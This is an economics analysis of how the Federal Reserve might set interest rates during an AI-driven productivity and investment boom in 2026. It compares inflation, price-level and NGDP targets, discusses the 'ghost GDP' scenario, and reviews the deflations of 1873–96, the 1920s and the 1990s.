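The Fed still needs to know how much growth people expect, which the simulations don't show. The Chicago Fed economists cite a survey led by their colleague Ezra Karger, in which the median economist, technology worker and member of the public all expected AI to raise productivity growth significantly over the next ten years. But people don't necessarily spend or invest in line with their survey answers.

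Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish look at bond markets instead and use the r* formula in reverse. If investors were sure that AI would soon make the economy grow by 30 percent a year, they would see little reason to save at ordinary interest rates. With a time preference of 1 percent and an aversion of 1, they would want a real return of about 31 percent. Real rates would also rise if investors expected AI to cause human extinction, because saving would be pointless. Chow and his co-authors infer from the modest level of long-term real rates that investors expect neither outcome soon.

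They prefer bonds to shares as evidence. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, so share prices could move either way. The companies that gain most from AI may also not be publicly traded yet.

The argument is strong against the view that investors confidently expect explosive growth, but much weaker against the view that they consider it possible. Take a 30-year inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment at the end, and suppose that consumption normally grows by 2 percent a year. The same formula gives these yields:

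| Chance that growth jumps to 30% a year after ten years | Real yield on the 30-year bond, % a year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 5.4 |
| Certain | 21 |

A 20 percent chance of explosive growth lowers the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about a fifth, because the payment would be nearly worthless to people who had become so rich. That adds less than a percentage point to the bond's annual yield. Larger government deficits could easily raise the yield by as much.

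The milder surge that the Fed is debating would move bond yields even less. One extra point of growth for ten years would add about a point to the ten-year real yield but only about a third of a point to the 30-year yield. The Fed can therefore use bond yields to rule out some extreme beliefs about AI, but not to tell whether people expect 30 percent or 60 percent of the extra growth from a moderate boom.

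### If the gains come late or never

In the Chicago simulations, productivity starts rising at once. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), by Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, studies a news shock, in which people learn that productivity will be much higher in four quarters. It uses a larger model of the American economy that includes investment. Households start spending more because they expect raises, and firms invest modestly more, but potential output stays the same, so the first year looks like an ordinary demand boom.

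| Do the gains arrive? | What the Fed does | First year | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Raises its rate, then cuts it | Output growth and inflation above normal | Capacity rises and inflation falls back towards 2 percent |
| Yes | Keeps its rate constant | Output growth and inflation rise substantially more | Inflation stays above target despite the gains |
| No | Raises its rate and keeps it above normal | Same as in the first case | Output and investment growth drop abruptly, but inflation stays high |

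In the model's second case, which is the most useful for the current debate, a central bank that tolerates inflation now cannot rely on AI's later gains to undo it. When the gains arrive, they raise r*, so a constant policy rate becomes more stimulating just as the economy needs less stimulus.

The outcome of the third case is less certain. Inflation stays high because potential output never rose as people expected and some of the earlier demand pressure persists. But a severe fall in share prices could cut spending by much more, especially if lenders also lost money on data centres. The bank would then want to cut its rate quickly.

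Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also point out that monetary policy does not affect whether productivity rises in their model. If firms need cheap finance to adopt AI, higher interest rates could delay the gains.

The St. Louis Fed economists' data suggest that productivity growth had fallen short of the optimism, at least until the end of 2025. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, had grown by 1.11 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, slightly below its historical average of 1.23 percent. In the last four quarters of that period it grew by only 0.32 percent. Output per hour grew much faster, so firms may have been giving workers more equipment or using what they already had more intensively.

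### The American economy at the end of 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles US GDP and the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the Fed's preferred measure of inflation. Most of the quarterly figures below come from the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The labour figures come from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and the 12-month inflation rates come from Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026).

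| Measure | Change, % |
|---|---|
| Real GDP, third quarter, annual rate | 4.3 |
| Nominal GDP, third quarter, annual rate | 6.2 |
| Real consumer spending and private fixed investment, third quarter, annual rate | 5.8 |
| Output per hour, third quarter, annual rate | 3.6 |
| Unit labour costs, third quarter, annual rate | −0.7 |
| PCE prices, third quarter, annual rate | 2.1 |
| PCE prices, 12 months to October | 3.8 |
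| Core PCE prices (without food and energy), 12 months to October | 3.3 |

Private spending grew faster than output, as one would expect during a build-out. The government first estimated real GDP growth at 3.4 percent. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending, AI construction and software. The productivity figure predates that revision, so it will probably be revised up too.

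The boom may already be slowing. Real consumer spending stalled in October, and households saved 4.1 percent of their income, up from 3.6 percent in September. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, reports estimated fourth-quarter growth of 2.9 percent in both GDP and private domestic spending.

AI is only one possible cause of the inflation. The Iran war, which began in February, sharply reduced oil supplies, and tariffs have raised the prices of some goods. Oil can't directly explain core inflation of 3.3 percent, because core inflation excludes energy prices, but it does raise other firms' costs. These figures don't show how much of the inflation comes from data centres.

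The Fed cut its rate by 1.75 percentage points between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. On September 16, 2026, it voted 12 to 0 to raise the rate by a quarter point, its first increase since 2023 (Federal Reserve, 2026). In October it held the rate at 3.75–4 percent, but Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack voted to raise it another quarter point (Rainey, 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*). By late November, investors expected a quarter-point increase at the December 8–9 meeting and another in January.

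Whether the current interest rate is too low depends heavily on which inflation figure one trusts. With r* at 1.1 percent and no output gap, the 1993 Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 5.8 percent using 12-month PCE inflation and about 5.1 percent using the core measure. But core prices rose at an annual rate of only 2.5 percent in the third quarter, which gives about 3.9 percent, almost exactly the Fed's current rate. If expected growth from AI has raised r* by half a point, all three rates are half a point higher.

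### The argument inside the Federal Reserve

Warsh, who became chairman in May, has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without adding to inflation, which might allow the Fed to lower interest rates. In October he cited productivity growth as one reason not to worry that strong growth was causing too much inflation. The third-quarter labour figures support his argument, because hourly pay rose at an annual rate of about 2.9 percent, less than output per hour, so wages weren't pushing prices up. BEA also reports that corporate profits rose by $206 billion, after a rise of $384 billion in the second quarter. If some of that increase comes from AI, competition could later turn it into lower prices.

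His colleagues accept that productivity lowers costs, but they doubt that it justifies lower interest rates now. Barr thinks the AI boom is unlikely to be a reason to cut rates, because firms' borrowing and households' optimism both raise the neutral rate. Goolsbee thinks the case for cutting depends on how much of the growth people already expect. Jefferson took a milder position in February, when he thought that persistently faster productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, at least temporarily, but might also help return inflation to 2 percent.

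Musalem makes the most direct argument for higher rates. In May his staff, using data through the first quarter, put the chance that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth at only 25 percent. He would restrain demand now and cut rates later if the gains arrive and inflation eases. If the Fed waited and the gains didn't arrive, inflation would be high and the public would have begun to doubt the target.

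He also rejects the idea that cheap credit would reduce inflation by speeding up AI investment. The idea assumes that AI will raise productivity growth and that the Fed's rate has much effect on AI investment. If investors began to doubt the 2 percent target, they would demand higher long-term rates, which would discourage AI investment.

Musalem's approach is safer when inflation is already well above target, but it could keep rates too high if the gains are real and mostly unexpected. In that case, the right response in the Chicago model is to cut rates by about 75 basis points for each extra point of growth. A bank that instead raised its rate by 50 basis points would hold back output that the economy could produce without excess inflation. The third-quarter figures make such gains more likely than they seemed in May, though one quarter of data isn't enough to be sure.

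Waller's position shows that someone can favour higher rates without believing that AI has raised r* much. In May he doubted the wealth effects Goolsbee had described, but by November, according to Xinhua, he had signalled that he could support a half-point increase to reduce inflation.

Warsh has become more cautious. On November 16 he described three possible futures, which he called illustrations, not forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the first, AI benefits both workers and owners of capital, and the economy stays close to full employment. In the second, growth is also strong, but automation pushes unemployment up, as Cook has warned. In the third, AI investment disappoints, share prices fall and the economy slows. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) notes that Warsh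 didn't mention inflation. That omission matters most for the third scenario, because the Fed could cut rates freely if inflation fell along with share prices, but not if it stayed high, as in the St. Louis model.

### The three targets when spending outruns capacity

All three targets would require a central bank to tighten during a build-out like this one, but by different amounts. In the worked example, before the build-out, capacity grows by 2 percent a year, inflation is 2 percent and spending grows by 4 percent. In year one, AI optimism raises spending growth to 7 percent. Firms strain to meet the orders, so output grows by 3 percent, faster than capacity, and inflation rises to 3.9 percent.

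In year two, the bank returns output to potential and gets back to its target. The table shows how much spending growth the bank can allow, depending on whether AI has started to add to capacity.

| Target | Spending growth if capacity still grows by 2% | Inflation | Spending growth if capacity grows by 5% | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation target of 2% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Price-level path rising 2% a year | 1.2% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
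| NGDP path rising 4% a year | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | −2.8% |

Until the productivity gains arrive, the two level targets are nearly the same, and both are much stricter than the inflation target because they require the central bank to reverse the first year's excess. Average hourly pay could then grow by only 1 or 2 percent, which would make wage rigidity a more serious problem.

Once the productivity gains arrive, the NGDP level target is by far the strictest of the three. The central bank still has to bring spending back to its old path, even though the economy could now absorb much more spending without inflation.

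Under either level target, the central bank would need to raise its policy rate by less if people believed it would return the price level or nominal GDP to its target path, because they would then expect low inflation.

A central bank that adjusts its NGDP path for potential growth risks raising the path too early. If it had believed the forecasts in year one and raised the path's growth rate from 4 to 7 percent before capacity growth picked up, spending would have been almost exactly on target while inflation reached 3.9 percent. Such a bank should therefore raise its path only for capacity gains that have already happened, even though it will then react late to a real surge.

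The ranking is less clear in the American figures for late 2026. Inflation over the 12 months to October was 1.8 points above target, which calls for tightening under an inflation target. If the Fed had started a 2 percent price-level path in October 2025, it would now need inflation of only about 0.2 percent over the next year to return to it. In the third quarter, however, PCE inflation was close to 2 percent, while nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent. Based on that quarter, an inflation-targeting Fed had almost nothing to correct, but a Fed with a 4 percent NGDP path starting in the second quarter would have found spending about half a percent above that path after three months.

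## Whether falling prices would do harm

A central bank that keeps to a fixed NGDP path lets prices fall once AI has raised capacity. In the worked example, prices fell by about 1 percent a year, and by 2.8 percent in the year after an investment boom. Many people associate falling prices with the 1930s, when output and employment also collapsed. Supporters of a fixed NGDP path argue that deflation caused by rising output does little damage.

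Economists often call this kind of deflation "good" and the kind caused by falling spending "bad". *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015), a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lists four ways deflation might reduce output: rigid wages, heavier debts, postponed purchases, and interest rates that reach the effective lower bound. Rigid wages matter when money wages grow slowly, whatever prices do. The table compares two economies in which prices fall by 1 percent in a year. The changes in r* are illustrative.

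| | Output rises | Spending falls |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | +4% | −4% |
| Real output | +5% | −3% |
| Price level | −1% | −1% |
| Debt payments that used to take 20% of national income | 19.2% | 20.8% |
| r* | Rises from 1% to 4% | Falls from 1% to −2% |
| Neutral policy rate if people expect prices to keep falling by 1% a year | 3% | −3% |

### Debts in fixed amounts of money

In 1933 the economist Irving Fisher described how debt and deflation can make each other worse. Borrowers in trouble sell what they own to repay their loans. The sales push prices down, and repaying bank loans shrinks the money supply, which lowers prices further. Lower prices raise the real value of the remaining debt. If a borrower repays $10,000 of a $100,000 loan while prices fall by 20 percent, the remaining $90,000 is worth as much as $112,500 was before. Firms' profits fall and they lay off workers,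 so more borrowers get into trouble.

Borio and colleagues report that in the United States between 1929 and 1933, real output fell by almost a third and consumer prices by almost a quarter. Total spending therefore roughly halved. Debt payments fixed in dollars that took a fifth of national income in 1929 would have taken about two fifths by 1933.

Fisher's spiral can start only if borrowers' money incomes no longer cover their debt payments. On a 4 percent NGDP path, average money income keeps growing as fast as borrowers expected when they took out their loans, so falling prices alone don't start the spiral.

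Some borrowers do worse than average, however. When AI's gains were concentrated in a fifth of the economy, prices there fell by about 13 percent a year on the NGDP path. A translation agency that adopts AI can make up for lower prices by selling more, but one that doesn't earns 24 percent less per job after two years, while its loan payments stay the same. Under a 2 percent inflation target it would earn 19 percent less, so it would struggle to repay under either regime.

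### Whether people would wait for lower prices

Falling prices give people no extra reason to postpone purchases if the central bank keeps the real interest rate equal to r*, because the reward for waiting is the real interest rate. Suppose a car costs $30,000, prices are falling by 1 percent a year and savings earn 3 percent. A buyer who waits a year saves $300 on the car and earns $900 in interest, a gain of $1,200. If prices are instead rising by 2 percent and savings earn 6 percent, the buyer earns $1,800 in interest and pays $600 more for the car, which is also a gain of $1,200. The real interest rate is 4 percent in both cases.

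In a slump, the lower bound may prevent this. In the economy where spending falls, for instance, a policy rate of zero leaves the real rate three points above r*. People then do postpone purchases, which makes the slump worse.

Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) considers a much more extreme case, in which AI causes radical deflation. It argues that people would still spend, because the new products would be so valuable to them and because they would know that an extra purchase would matter less later, when they had plenty. American spending on AI computing offers some support, since it soared in 2024 and 2025 even though buyers could expect better chips if they waited. But firms racing their competitors have a reason to buy early that a family replacing its sofa doesn't have.

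### The lower bound when prices fall by design

The neutral policy rate is r* plus expected inflation. With an aversion to uneven consumption of 1, which economists call log utility, each extra point of expected growth raises r* by one point. The neutral rate is then

time preference + real growth per person + inflation = time preference + growth of spending per person

That is why faster growth leaves the neutral policy rate unchanged on a fixed NGDP path. The table shows how that rate changes when r* responds more or less strongly to growth, starting from real growth of 2 percent, an r* of 1 percent and a neutral policy rate of 3 percent.

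| Rise in r* for each extra point of growth | 5% growth, inflation target of 2% | 5% growth, NGDP path rising 4% a year | 10% growth, NGDP path rising 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.0% | −4.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 1.5% | −0.5% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1.4 | 7.2% | 4.2% | 6.7% |

In his Mercatus Center interview, Halperin treats a one-for-one response as the benchmark. The best estimate in his paper with Chow and Mazlish implies a response of about 1.4. At that value, a surge would push the neutral rate further above zero even on the NGDP path. With a response of 0.5, the neutral rate on that path would be only 1.5 percent, leaving the central bank little room to cut in a recession.

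These figures assume that people foresee the surge. If they don't, r* stays at 1 percent, but they still expect 2 percent inflation, so the neutral nominal rate remains 3 percent. The lower bound becomes a danger when people expect prices to fall but don't expect to get richer themselves.

Fear of losing a job could have that effect. Suppose a household expects its consumption to grow by 4.5 percent next year but sees a 5 percent chance that AI will cut it to half its present level. With log utility, an extra dollar of consumption next year is worth

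0.95 ÷ 1.045 + 0.05 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.009

times as much as an extra dollar now. With a time preference of 1 percent, the household is willing to save at a real interest rate of about 0.1 percent. Without the risk, it would have wanted 5.5 percent. If everybody felt this way, the neutral policy rate would be about −0.9 percent on the NGDP path and 2.1 percent under a 2 percent inflation target. Unemployment insurance would reduce the effect, as would wealthy households that don't depend on wages. Still, a fairly small risk of a very large loss can outweigh several points of growth, and this seems a better reason to avoid deflation than the fear that shoppers will wait for bargains.

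r* can also fall if the gains go to people who save most of them. Fornaro and Wolf simulate automation that raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent. At full employment, output would eventually rise by 10 percent. If the central bank instead keeps the real interest rate constant, output multiplied by capital's share doesn't change in their model, so output falls by about 7 percent (0.40 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.93). Workers lose income they would have spent, and firms invest less because they expect weak sales.

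In this simulation r* first rises, because firms need new equipment, and later drops below its starting level. If the return on safe bonds starts at 0.5 percent, the central bank eventually reaches the lower bound. Fornaro and Wolf assume that the real rate can't fall below zero, which is the limit when people expect no inflation. With 2 percent expected inflation, the real rate could fall to −2 percent.

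If capacity grew by an extra 10 percent over five years, inflation under an NGDP path would be close to zero for those years, while heavy investment was still keeping r* high. By the time r* fell, growth would be nearly back to normal and inflation nearly back to 2 percent, so the bank would have about as much room to cut rates as under an inflation target. A long surge in which r* fell early would be much harder to manage. The bank would then have to rely on its promise to return spending to the path, or on help from the government.

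### The "ghost GDP" scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini Research, February 2026), an investment newsletter's fictional memo from June 2028, describes a slump of this kind. In the memo, firms replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. Displaced workers spend less, which pushes other firms to cut costs in the same way. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, share prices fall 38 percent, and households with excellent credit records start to miss mortgage payments. The memo uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

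Citrini Research called its memo a scenario, not a prediction, but *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that it preoccupied Wall Street for a week. American private spending was still growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026, but that doesn't refute the memo, because its recession is set in 2027.

The memo's figures are less alarming than its story. The labour share falls from 56 to 46 percent in four years, while nominal GDP at first grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate. If nominal GDP grew by 5 percent a year throughout, total nominal labour income would be almost the same after four years as at the start (1.05⁴ × 46 ÷ 56 ≈ 1.00). Workers as a group would have as much money for mortgage payments as before, though many would be in serious trouble. The memo's story therefore depends on a fall in total spending, which happens only after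 the recession begins.

Halperin objects that the income workers lose must go to someone else. In one of the memo's examples, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its staff lose $30 million. AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners or to its customers through lower prices. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, adds that owners spend part of their income and save the rest, and that savings finance investment. GDP can't rise while every kind of spending falls.

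This rules out ghost GDP as a matter of accounting, but it doesn't rule out a slump. Income still equals output in a depression, but both are lower. Whether one occurs depends on whether investment rises enough to replace the spending that workers cut. In an essay about the same fear, Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents. If ten percent of national income moves from workers to owners, as in the memo, consumption falls by 7 percent of GDP. If investment and other spending didn't change, the effects would multiply until output was about 15 percent lower.

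In the memo, the largest cloud companies invest $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, an annual rate of only about 2 percent of American GDP. This spending supports demand, as Albrecht says, but it could not fill the whole gap. Lower interest rates would have to encourage other investment and more spending by owners, or the government would have to act.

Imas also works through a much larger shift, in which the labour share collapses from 60 to 5 percent. Output then falls by 48 percent in his simplest model. In a version with investment, firms would have to invest more than half of output to keep it steady, compared with 15 percent before. He thinks output is unlikely to fall, because labour's share probably won't drop so far, owners will find new things to buy, and governments will respond before GDP shrinks. The economist Brad DeLong, quoted in Barro's newsletter, finds no explanation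 in the Citrini memo for why consumption would collapse if productivity gains raise most people's real incomes. That is a fair criticism of the memo's reasoning, but the memo assumes that most office workers' incomes fall.

Chen (2026) offers a more coherent version of ghost GDP, in which money changes hands more slowly as labour's share falls. In the monetarist equation, a 5 percent fall in velocity lowers nominal GDP by 5 percent if the money supply stays the same. A central bank that wanted spending to grow by 4 percent would need about 9.5 percent more money. It could easily supply that in ordinary times, but at the lower bound people might hold the extra money rather than spend it.

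The targets would lead to different responses. A central bank with a 4 percent nominal GDP path would tighten while nominal GDP was growing by 6 or 7 percent, even as office workers lost their jobs. If spending then fell by 2 percent in a year, while output fell by 3 percent and AI raised capacity by 5 percent, prices would rise by about 1 percent. A bank with an inflation or price-level target would see a miss of only one percentage point, while a bank with a nominal GDP path would find spending 6 percent too low and ease aggressively. A flexible inflation targeter would also respond to the output gap of nearly 8 percent, but only if it knew how much capacity had grown.

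Strict inflation targeting could do worse still. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, automation at first raises inflation because it reduces the demand for labour faster than it lowers costs. Keeping everyone employed then requires lower real wages, and since money wages are rigid, prices have to rise. A central bank that prevents this rise causes unemployment at the start of the transition.

Rate cuts would not bring back a job lost to AI, such as that of the paralegal whom AI could replace for $2 an hour, but they could keep other employers hiring. The same applies to Citrini Research's example of a $180,000 product manager whose work an AI agent can do for $200 a month, though Citrini claims that rate cuts could not help because they would not change that comparison.

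### Deflation and growth since 1870

Historical data show a much weaker link between falling prices and falling output than the 1930s suggest. Kehoe and Atkeson (2004), in *Deflation and Depression*, compared inflation with real growth in 17 countries over more than 100 years and found a link in the 1930s but virtually none in the rest of the data. According to Mises Daily, an outlet hostile to inflation targeting, they estimated that inflation one percentage point lower went with growth 0.11 points lower before the Second World War, and found no significant link after it. Even if the prewar link was causal, the three-point difference in inflation between the NGDP path and a 2 percent target would lower growth by only about a third of a point a year.

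Benhabib (2006), in *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link*, questioned using a straight line to describe the relationship between inflation and growth. Growth may rise with inflation when inflation is negative or moderate, and fall with it when inflation is high. A single slope averages these two effects and can hide both.

Borio and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing years of deflation with years of inflation in up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. The growth figures are for real GDP per person.

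| Period | Years of deflation in the sample | Growth in those years, % | Growth in years of inflation, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard, 1870–1913 | 294 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1920–28 | 100 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 1929–38 | 140 | −0.8 | 3.5 |
| 1947–2013 | 129 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

They also looked at persistent deflations, in which the price level fell over at least five years. Under the gold standard, growth was 0.6 percentage points lower in the five years after prices peaked than in the five years before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Between the wars, growth was 3.6 points lower.

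Even the evidence from the 1930s is less clear than it seems, because similar falls in prices accompanied very different falls in output. Between 1929 and 1933, consumer prices fell by a median of about 18 percent in the countries Borio and colleagues compared, not much less than in the United States. The median fall in output was roughly 7 percent, against almost a third in the United States, where banks had failed and share and house prices had collapsed.

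Borio and colleagues found that weak growth was more strongly linked to falling asset prices, especially house prices since 1945, than to falling consumer prices. High private debt made falls in property prices more damaging, but they found no sign that it did the same for falls in consumer prices.

These averages don't separate good deflation from bad. Growth of 1.5 percent in deflation years could be an average of booms and slumps that both lowered prices. Earlier researchers, including Bordo and Filardo in *Deflation in a Historical Perspective* (2005), called the gold-standard deflations "good" because output kept growing. In 2004 Michael Bordo, John Landon-Lane and Angela Redish tried to separate the causes statistically for the United States, Britain and Germany. They concluded that growing supply and a shortage of money had both lowered prices in the late nineteenth century, and that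 the shortage had done little harm to output.

### The United States and Britain, 1873–96

The longest of these deflations began in 1873. Railways, steamships and new machinery were making goods cheaper to produce and deliver, while more countries were adopting the gold standard and the gold supply was growing slowly. American consumer prices fell by about 30 percent over 23 years, or 1.6 percent a year, while real output more than doubled. Total spending therefore grew about as fast as the population, which is close to what the labour version of Selgin's productivity norm requires.

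Average money wages in the United States fell in the 1870s, recovered in the 1880s and ended the period slightly below where they started. Prices fell much further, so a worker's pay bought roughly a third more. In Britain, wholesale prices fell about 45 percent, money wages rose slightly overall, and real wages also rose by about a third. Interest rates stayed well above zero, so the lower bound was not a constraint.

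These averages include some terrible years. After a banking panic in 1873, the United States had a contraction of more than five years, the longest in its recorded history. Another panic in 1893 pushed unemployment above 10 percent for several years. In Britain, trade-union records show similar rates in 1879 and 1886. Much of the harm came when spending collapsed, and an NGDP path is meant to prevent such collapses.

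Farmers suffered from the deflation in better years too. Wheat sold for more than $1 a bushel in the early 1870s and about 50 cents in 1894. A farmer who owed $1,000 had once needed fewer than 1,000 bushels to repay it and now needed about 2,000. Most farm mortgages ran for five years or less, though, so a typical borrower lost less than this comparison implies. At the average pace of decline, repaying a five-year loan took about 18 percent more wheat than it would have at the start. Part of the problem was that new land and cheap transport had made American wheat plentiful, which hurt British farmers too, and no monetary policy could have changed that.

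Indebted farmers became a political force. They demanded more paper money and then the free coinage of silver, which would have raised prices. The People's Party won more than a million votes in the 1892 presidential election. In 1896 William Jennings Bryan ran for president as a Democrat against the gold standard and lost. Soon afterwards, new gold from South Africa and the Klondike raised prices anyway, and the movement faded.

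The political history may be more relevant to an AI surge than the growth figures. The average worker gained from falling prices, but borrowers in the sectors where prices fell fastest blamed the monetary system, and they had enough votes to threaten it. A central bank that let AI lower prices might face the same anger from people whose work AI had made cheap.

### Whether the record applies to indebted economies

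Critics of deflation doubt that the gold-standard years are a good guide to economies with large household debts. The Citrini memo puts American home mortgages at about $13 trillion, roughly two fifths of a year's GDP, and many run for 30 years. Persistent deflations have also been rare since these debts grew. Borio and colleagues count only four after 1945, two in Japan and one each in China and Hong Kong. They did not find that debt makes consumer-price deflation more harmful, but with so few cases, that is weak evidence that it doesn't.

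In the worked example, under the NGDP path, the average borrower's payments took up no more of their income than expected. But for a borrower who gained no extra real income from the surge, each dollar still owed after five years would be worth about 16 percent more in goods than expected. The more unequally AI's gains are distributed, the more borrowers will be in that position, and the stronger the case for keeping inflation at 2 percent.

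Wages were also more flexible in the nineteenth century. Average money wages were flat for 23 years, so employers could lower relative pay only by cutting money wages. A 4 percent NGDP path would create much less need for such cuts than the gold standard did, since average pay would probably still rise.

The BIS findings on property can support either side. If house prices keep pace with average money incomes, they rise by about 3.5 percent a year on the NGDP path even while consumer prices fall, so productivity-led deflation need not reduce the value of the homes that secure mortgages. Under an inflation target they would rise by more than 6 percent a year, which would give lenders more protection but could encourage the kind of credit boom that ends in a property crash. If AI replaced the office jobs a city depended on, house prices there could fall under either regime, though they would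 have to fall further in dollars on the NGDP path.

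## What happened in the productivity booms of the 1920s, the 1990s and the early 2000s

Supporters of letting prices fall also have a historical argument against inflation targeting. Three times in the past century, American output per hour grew unusually fast while consumer prices rose slowly or not at all. Each time, share or house prices soared and then crashed. Critics of inflation targeting blame these booms and crashes on the extra spending that kept consumer prices from falling.

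| | 1923–29 | 1996–2000 | 2002–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, % a year | 2.3 | 3.1 | about 3.5 |
| Consumer price inflation, % a year | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| NGDP growth, % a year | 3.3 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Fed's interest rate, % | 3 to 6 | 4.75 to 6.5 | 1 to 2.25 |
| Final-year NGDP compared with a 4% path | 4% below | 10% above | 2% above |
| Final-year NGDP compared with a 5% path | 10% below | 5% above | 2% below |
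| What followed | Share crash, Great Depression | Share crash, mild recession | Housing crash, 2008 financial crisis |

The 3.1 percent figure comes from Wolman (2026), *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, and covers nonfinancial corporations in 1996–99. Their output per hour had grown by 1.9 percent a year in 1971–95. The 1920s figure is the economic historian Alexander Field's estimate for private nonfarm business in 1919–29. The other figures are based on official statistics. The 1920s interest rate is the rate the New York Fed charged banks. The NGDP paths start in 1923, 1995 and 2000, so none begins in a recession.

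A fixed NGDP path would clearly have required tighter policy only in the late 1990s. In the 1920s total spending grew more slowly than the 4 percent a year that Sumner recommends today. Under the labour version of Selgin's much stricter productivity norm, spending in the 1920s would have grown by only about 1 percent a year, and prices would have fallen by about 2 percent a year.

### Stable prices before the crash of 1929

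Before factories switched to electricity, a single steam engine drove all the machines in a building through shafts and belts. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work and run assembly lines. By Field's estimate, manufacturing productivity grew by about 5 percent a year. Consumer prices were nevertheless the same in 1929 as in 1923.

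Friedrich Hayek thought prices should have fallen. *Hayek's Monetary Theory and Policy* (White, 1999) says his early work criticised economists who wanted the central bank to expand the money supply in step with output. In a growing economy with a constant money supply, prices would fall. Like Selgin later, Hayek blamed cheap credit for investment that could not last. In 1934, Lionel Robbins applied this theory to the Depression. He blamed the Fed for keeping rates low to help Britain stay on the gold standard, and thought central bankers had overlooked the danger because the credit boom increased supply as well as demand.

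Selgin describes a second mechanism in *Less Than Zero*, which the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016) has put online. Workers notice changes in their pay at once but changes in the price level only later. If the central bank raises spending to keep prices steady after a productivity gain, employers bid up money wages. Workers think the higher pay may be temporary, so they work more while it lasts, and output rises above its natural level. If prices fall instead, money wages don't change and nobody is misled. Selgin compares a stable price level to a barometer that gives the same reading whatever the weather.

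*The Great Depression as a Credit Boom Gone Wrong* (Eichengreen and Mitchener, 2003) tested a modern version of Hayek's view with data from 16 countries. It concluded that this view helps explain both the boom and the slump, especially when combined with the structure of the financial system. Credit was plentiful in the United States because the country had accumulated gold during the First World War and lenders had found new ways to lend. Investors could buy shares with 10 percent down and borrow the rest. A typical share portfolio gained almost 30 percent in 1927 and more than 30 percent in 1928, which persuaded people that shares could only go up.

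In 1963, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz gave the best-known rival explanation of the slump. They blamed the Fed for tightening in 1928 and 1929 to stop share speculation, and then for letting the money supply shrink by a third as banks failed. Bordo (2017) likewise doubts that a credit boom caused the slump, and thinks failed Fed policy and the gold standard are more likely causes. Others dispute that there was a bubble. The economist Allan Meltzer argued that share prices had risen no faster than company earnings.

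These accounts partly explain different things. A credit boom may explain why the economy turned down in 1929, but many such booms end without output falling by almost a third. Friedman and Schwartz better explain the depth of the slump. Under any of the three targets, the Fed would have had to ease after 1929, because prices and spending were both collapsing. The Depression is therefore strong evidence against letting spending collapse but weak evidence for letting prices fall during a boom. Robbins later regretted advising against trying to stabilise prices once the slump had begun.

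The 1920s are also an imperfect test of price stability as a policy, because the Fed had no official price target and opposed bills in Congress that would have given it one. Eichengreen and Mitchener attribute the lack of inflation partly to the gold standard's fixed exchange rates. In the published version of their paper (2004), they also blame central banks for having no stable rules to guide their greater discretion. This criticism supports having a rule but doesn't show which rule to adopt.

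### Greenspan's bet in 1996

In the 1990s, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan inferred from profits, wages and prices that productivity was accelerating, before the official figures showed it. If hourly pay is rising by 4 percent while firms barely raise their prices and their profit margins grow, their unit costs can't be rising much, so output per hour must be growing by nearly 4 percent.

The official figures showed something different, partly because they recorded no productivity gains in services for 20 years, which Greenspan found implausible. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) reports that a study he commissioned in 1996 found that the official data implied a productivity decline of about half a percent a year for two decades in unincorporated service businesses. He had already told colleagues in December 1995 that "the data are lousy".

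Later data revisions proved Alan Greenspan right that productivity growth was rising in the mid-1990s. The first estimates showed it slowing from 3.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later. Revised data show that it rose from 1.6 to 2.5 percent over the same period, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

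In the second half of 1996 unemployment was falling, and a substantial minority of the Fed's policy committee wanted to raise the interest rate. Greenspan persuaded the committee to keep it at 5.25 percent. He believed workers feared losing their jobs to automation and so were not demanding large raises. By December 1997 unemployment was down to 4.7 percent, and core inflation was still drifting lower.

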